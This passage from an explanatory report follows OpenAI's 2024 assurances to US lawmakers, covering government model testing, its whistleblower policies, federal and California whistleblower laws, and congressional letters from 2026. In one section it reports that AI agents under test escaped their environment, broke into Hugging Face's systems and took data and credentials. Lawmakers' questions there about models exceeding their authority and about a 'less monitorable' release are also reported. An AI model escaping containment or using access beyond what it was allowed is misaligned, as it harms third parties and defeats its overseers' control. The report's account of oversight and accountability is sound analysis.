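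The agreement was not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, but NIST mentioned no power to delay or stop a release, which Warren and Trahan had asked about. So OpenAI had agreed to let the government look at its models but kept the decision about when to launch them.

The agreement has survived a change of president and two changes to the institute's name. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would put more emphasis on the commercial potential of AI but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence",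 according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In May 2026, a spokesperson said the partnership with OpenAI was "ongoing" under an updated memorandum, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, and that companies often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. The total is not broken down by company and doesn't show how many OpenAI models the center tested or whether the results changed a launch.

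OpenAI renewed its assurance in June 2026, when it agreed to comply with a voluntary executive order on government review of models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes it difficult for outsiders to know what OpenAI has agreed to.

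The testers' independence is also now in some doubt. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Still, government access is the assurance that has held up best. It was also among the assurances that constrained OpenAI least, because the company could always launch anyway.

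### The Integrity Line and the whistleblower policy

Kwon cited the Integrity Line as evidence that staff could raise concerns safely, and dated it to March 2024. In a January 2026 post, OpenAI (2026) gave the date as April. Either month is before the Right to Warn letter and the Vox story about the exit agreements, so OpenAI did not create the line in response to that publicity. But the people who signed the letter were still not persuaded that they had an adequate way to raise concerns.

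OpenAI published its whistleblower policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. It was the first leading AI company to do so, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). The three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024) allowed staff to go to the SEC or any other agency that enforces laws, and barred managers from retaliating against people who raised concerns in good faith.

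The 2024 policy had a large gap because it treated an AI safety concern as possible misconduct only if someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI referred objections about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. An employee who thought the company was rushing a launch, as some did with GPT-4o, might have ended up complaining to the team responsible for it.

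The 13-page January 2026 version is much better. OpenAI (2026) made safety concerns a separate category, covering any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in launch processes and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework. Staff may go to outside authorities, now explicitly including Congress, without telling OpenAI first. This directly addresses the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC that employees needed the company's consent.

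In the new policy, OpenAI also publicly answers the senators' question about where reports go. Its compliance team runs the Integrity Line and reviews safety concerns with relevant experts. The team can then pass them to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI aims to acknowledge allegations of misconduct within two business days and normally aims to give an update within 30 days.

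AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier policy, and found that the company had significantly or partly addressed eight. OpenAI told the group it was already revising the policy before it received them. AIWI called the result the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company, but still saw serious gaps:

- Employees may not be able to enforce OpenAI's promises in court where these go beyond existing law.
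- It is unclear how independent the compliance team is of the legal department and executives.
- There is no stated way to appeal, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders.
- OpenAI does not commit to reporting on how well the system works.

The last of these gaps relates to Warren and Trahan's question about how many reports the Integrity Line had received and how many reached the board. Without such numbers, outsiders can judge what the policy says but not how OpenAI treats people in practice. The company's treatment of people came up again when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

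The policy also lacks some of the protections the Right to Warn signatories wanted. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures, and it counts leaks to the media as misconduct. Some such rule is reasonable for a company worried about espionage, but it means that an employee who has tried the hotline and the regulators without success generally cannot take confidential evidence to the public.

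### Protection against theft

OpenAI's answer to the senators on model theft is unknown. The company would have had good reason to keep it vague, because a detailed public description of its defences would also help attackers. It may have offered the senators a confidential briefing.

OpenAI's later public statements do not supply the missing information. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "exploring novel controls to protect our technology" and had funded outside security researchers through a grant programme. A company could write that whatever the quality of its security. The senators could not learn from the update whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses behind the 2023 breach or how it had responded to Aschenbrenner's memo.

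### The other two letters

No public reply to Grassley or to Warren and Trahan has turned up, though one may exist, and OpenAI may have answered either letter privately. Such replies sometimes become public. In December 2024, for example, an OpenAI policy executive answered Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Rick Scott about sexual images made without consent, and the letter is on a Senate website (Park, 2024).

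Grassley got a public statement from OpenAI, in which Bourgeois said that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency and that the company had updated its documents. The statement was relevant to Grassley's first question, but he had asked for the new contracts. The policy OpenAI published in October 2024 came closer to what he had requested, though it would not show the contract an employee had signed.

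His other questions, about employees' requests to speak to federal authorities and about SEC investigations, have no known public answer. The same is true of Warren and Trahan's requests for a list of products that had skipped safety reviews and for records of how OpenAI handled Altman's conflicts of interest.

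## What did Congress and regulators do next?

### The September 2024 hearing

On 17 September 2024, less than six weeks after Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee took sworn testimony from four people who had worked at AI companies or sat on their boards. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing. Nobody then at OpenAI testified, but two former insiders did. Helen Toner had been on its board until November 2023. William Saunders had been a researcher there for three years, most recently on the Superalignment team. He had resigned in February 2024 and then signed the Right to Warn letter.

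In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told the senators that OpenAI's internal security "was not prioritized". He said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

Such a theft would have been much more serious than the 2023 breach. But Saunders claimed only that insiders could have committed one, not that anyone had. He also did not say in his statement when the vulnerabilities existed or whether OpenAI had fixed them.

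According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, he said the problem arose because OpenAI cared about "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. He described safety testing in similar terms, saying the company often told customers a release date before working out how much testing would fit.

Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact in government and for legal protection for whistleblowers even when they did not suspect a crime. Toner added that, without such protection, a worried employee has to guess whether a problem is financial enough for the SEC's rules to cover it. Blumenthal agreed that this was an important gap.

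### The SEC after the complaint

In July 2024, whistleblowers urged the SEC to act swiftly and aggressively on their complaint about OpenAI's contracts, ABC News reported. More than two years later, no SEC fine, settlement or announcement on the complaint has turned up.

The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated OpenAI over the complaint and closed the case without announcing it, or it may still be investigating. OpenAI could clear up some of this by answering Grassley's 2024 question about SEC investigations.

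### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the Senate on 15 May 2025. Schatz, who had written to OpenAI separately from Grassley the summer before, was one of five original co-sponsors. The six sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley now chaired, cited his letter to Altman in the background section of its press release *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

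The text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It would forbid employers to punish them for reporting any of the following:

- a security failure that could let someone acquire a leading AI system "by theft or other means";
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

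The person must reasonably believe that the conduct falls into one of these categories, but does not have to be right. Reports count if they go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the conduct, but not if they go to a newspaper.

The danger test is the most important change for people like the Right to Warn signatories, because it applies even when no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues pointed out that federal whistleblower law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

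It has limits, though. An employee who thinks AI in general is moving too fast has no specific danger to report. The staff who complained about the rushed tests of GPT-4o might have struggled too, because they objected to the company's habits rather than to a danger in that model.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal fees. The bill does not mention equity, which could be most of the money at stake for an OpenAI employee, so a court might have to decide whether lost equity counts as pay that the employer must double.

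The bill also forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment". This could help a former employee excluded from a company's tender offer for reporting a danger to Congress. However, the bill does not mention tender offers, and OpenAI could dispute what the phrase means.

No contract could waive these rights. An employer also could not require someone to go through arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, before using the bill's remedies. An exit agreement like OpenAI's from 2023 therefore could not have removed a former employee's protection for going to Congress.

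But the bill would not ban such agreements or fine a company for using them. It would apply once an employer retaliates against someone who has made a report, whereas SEC Rule 21F-17(a) can apply to a contract that merely deters people from reporting. The bill would not help an employee who does not know about the new law and is scared by a contract into staying quiet.

### From committee to the defence bill

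The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Grassley does not chair. Later in 2025, 22 groups led by the National Whistleblower Center wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. No record of a committee vote on the bill has been found.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress treats this bill as essential, so members often attach proposals that would never get a vote on their own. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also said it extended the protections to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them.

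By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. There is no sign that the Senate has adopted the whistleblower amendment or that the protections have become law, and the amendment's status in December 2026 is unclear. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, S. 1792 will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

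A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has whistleblower provisions of its own. Sayidali and colleagues thought Grassley's were stronger.

### California's SB 53

California acted faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI.

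Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how they manage them. When OpenAI made its public assurances in 2024, its staff had no such law to cite if they thought an assurance was false.

Reporting a danger is harder when nobody has broken the law. SB 53 protects such reports only when they come from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level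 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

LawAI noted that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough to qualify an employee for protection. That threshold is odd, and employees would have to estimate how many people an unprecedented event could kill before knowing whether they are safe to speak. The federal bill has no such threshold.

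The state legislature narrowed the protections late in the process. An amendment weakened the bill as it left committee on 29 August 2025, and further amendments on 5 September made dozens of changes, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, said soon afterwards that he could not recall many of the details. His office said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions, but would not say who had asked for which edits.

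Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that the law covered only select safety staff and left many other insiders exposed. This may be too pessimistic, since LawAI thought a court could read "covered employee" to include anyone responsible for information security, though it could also limit the term to a small safety team. That uncertainty is a problem for employees, who have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled. The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing.

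Under SB 53, a company that retaliates against a whistleblower faces a state fine of at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations. The employee can also sue for damages, and a lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

SB 53 improves on the federal bill in one way, by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief the board every quarter on reports and responses. This makes it harder for executives to keep reports from directors, but the law does not make public how many reports reach the board, which Warren and Trahan had wanted to know.

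### An employee who reports weak security

Saunders described roughly this situation: an engineer at OpenAI finds that hundreds of colleagues could copy the weights of its best model, but nobody has stolen anything and the company has broken no law. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

Under the federal bill, the engineer would have a strong case. A security lapse that could allow the theft of a leading model is enough, so the engineer would not need to show that the theft would endanger anyone. They could tell their manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Reporting to the board might be less safe, because the bill protects internal reports to people "working for the employer" and an outside director may not count. The sponsors should fix this, since Aschenbrenner sent his memo to board members.

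SB 53 gives the same engineer much less protection. They would first have to be a covered employee, a category that might include someone in security but might exclude a researcher who stumbled on the problem. They would also need reasonable cause to believe that the weakness created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, for example that thieves would use the model to build a biological weapon. That becomes easier to argue as models become more capable, but it is still a demanding standard for someone who has found a bad access control.

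The engineer would be much better off if OpenAI had promised stronger security in its published framework and failed to provide it, because that would violate SB 53, and any employee can report such a violation. The state law therefore works best when a company has made precise promises, but it also gives companies some reason to make vague ones.

### The letters of 2026

Members of Congress kept writing letters while these bills moved slowly or not at all. On 29 April 2026, Grassley and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. The recipients included Altman, as well as Sutskever and Murati, who by then ran their own companies. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) includes the standard version of the letter.

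In 2024, Schatz and his colleagues had asked how OpenAI protected itself against theft. Banks and Grassley asked whether each company believed it could robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers, how many people had privileged access to the weights, and how that number had changed. Given Saunders's testimony about hundreds of engineers, the number of people with access was the right one to request. They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and which roles were closed to them. The number of Chinese nationals is a poorer measure of risk, since it counts people who have done nothing wrong and misses anyone else a foreign government might recruit.

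The senators also asked whether the companies would notify the US government of a suspected theft by a foreign actor, and asked any company without a policy on this to explain why. The 2024 letters had not covered this, despite the 2023 breach. The companies had until 26 May to reply, but no public replies have been found.

The next letters came after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

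On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members sent Altman 23 questions, many with several parts, and asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident. The letter set a deadline of 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August, pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports from other companies, and assessments by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

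This was much more than OpenAI is known to have given anyone in 2024. The outside groups had seen internal records, and their findings made the incident look worse than the company's first account had. But OpenAI did not publish the logs. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a letter of 2 September, and objected that "hand-picked investigators" had received only six days of supervised access. He listed questions that he said remained unanswered, including:

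- how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access during training or testing;
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place;
- how many times in the past year models used inside the company had exceeded their authority, and how many of those cases it had disclosed;
- whether it had told law enforcement or any other government agency about the incident;
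- what had happened to the data and credentials the models took.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep some of the logs private, since they could contain other companies' data or help someone repeat the attack. Those reasons do not apply to the number of incidents or to the question about law enforcement, which needs only a yes or no. Casar gave OpenAI until 15 September to answer in full. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did.

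Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2024 hearing, wrote alone on 9 September with seven questions. His letter (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026) asked for a list of all incidents in which agents had escaped containment, and whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that the company had given the two groups data on only one week. Casar also described limited access, but to a period of more than two weeks, from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal or the Times may have confused the length of the investigators' visit with the period they studied.

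Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after disclosing that it was "less monitorable". He asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had pointed to in its 2024 reply, had learned of the incidents, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The deadline for a reply was 24 September, and no public answer has turned up.

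### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

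The three researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

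Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also involved a dispute over whether material he had shared with outsiders was sensitive. The public cannot judge either case without seeing what the researchers shared.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argued that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such cases and that other employees notice them.

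Chan's report included no reaction from Congress, but it came out the same day, so members had had little time to respond. It is unclear whether any of them has since asked OpenAI about the dismissals. Blumenthal had cited a post from Korbak's X account in his September letter, but there is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI's decision.

Neither the federal bill nor SB 53 would clearly have protected what Korbak described. Both cover reports to government and to certain people inside the company, but METR is a private non-profit. An employee who told a senator about a dangerous model would have a claim under the federal bill, but one who told outside investigators invited by the employer might not.
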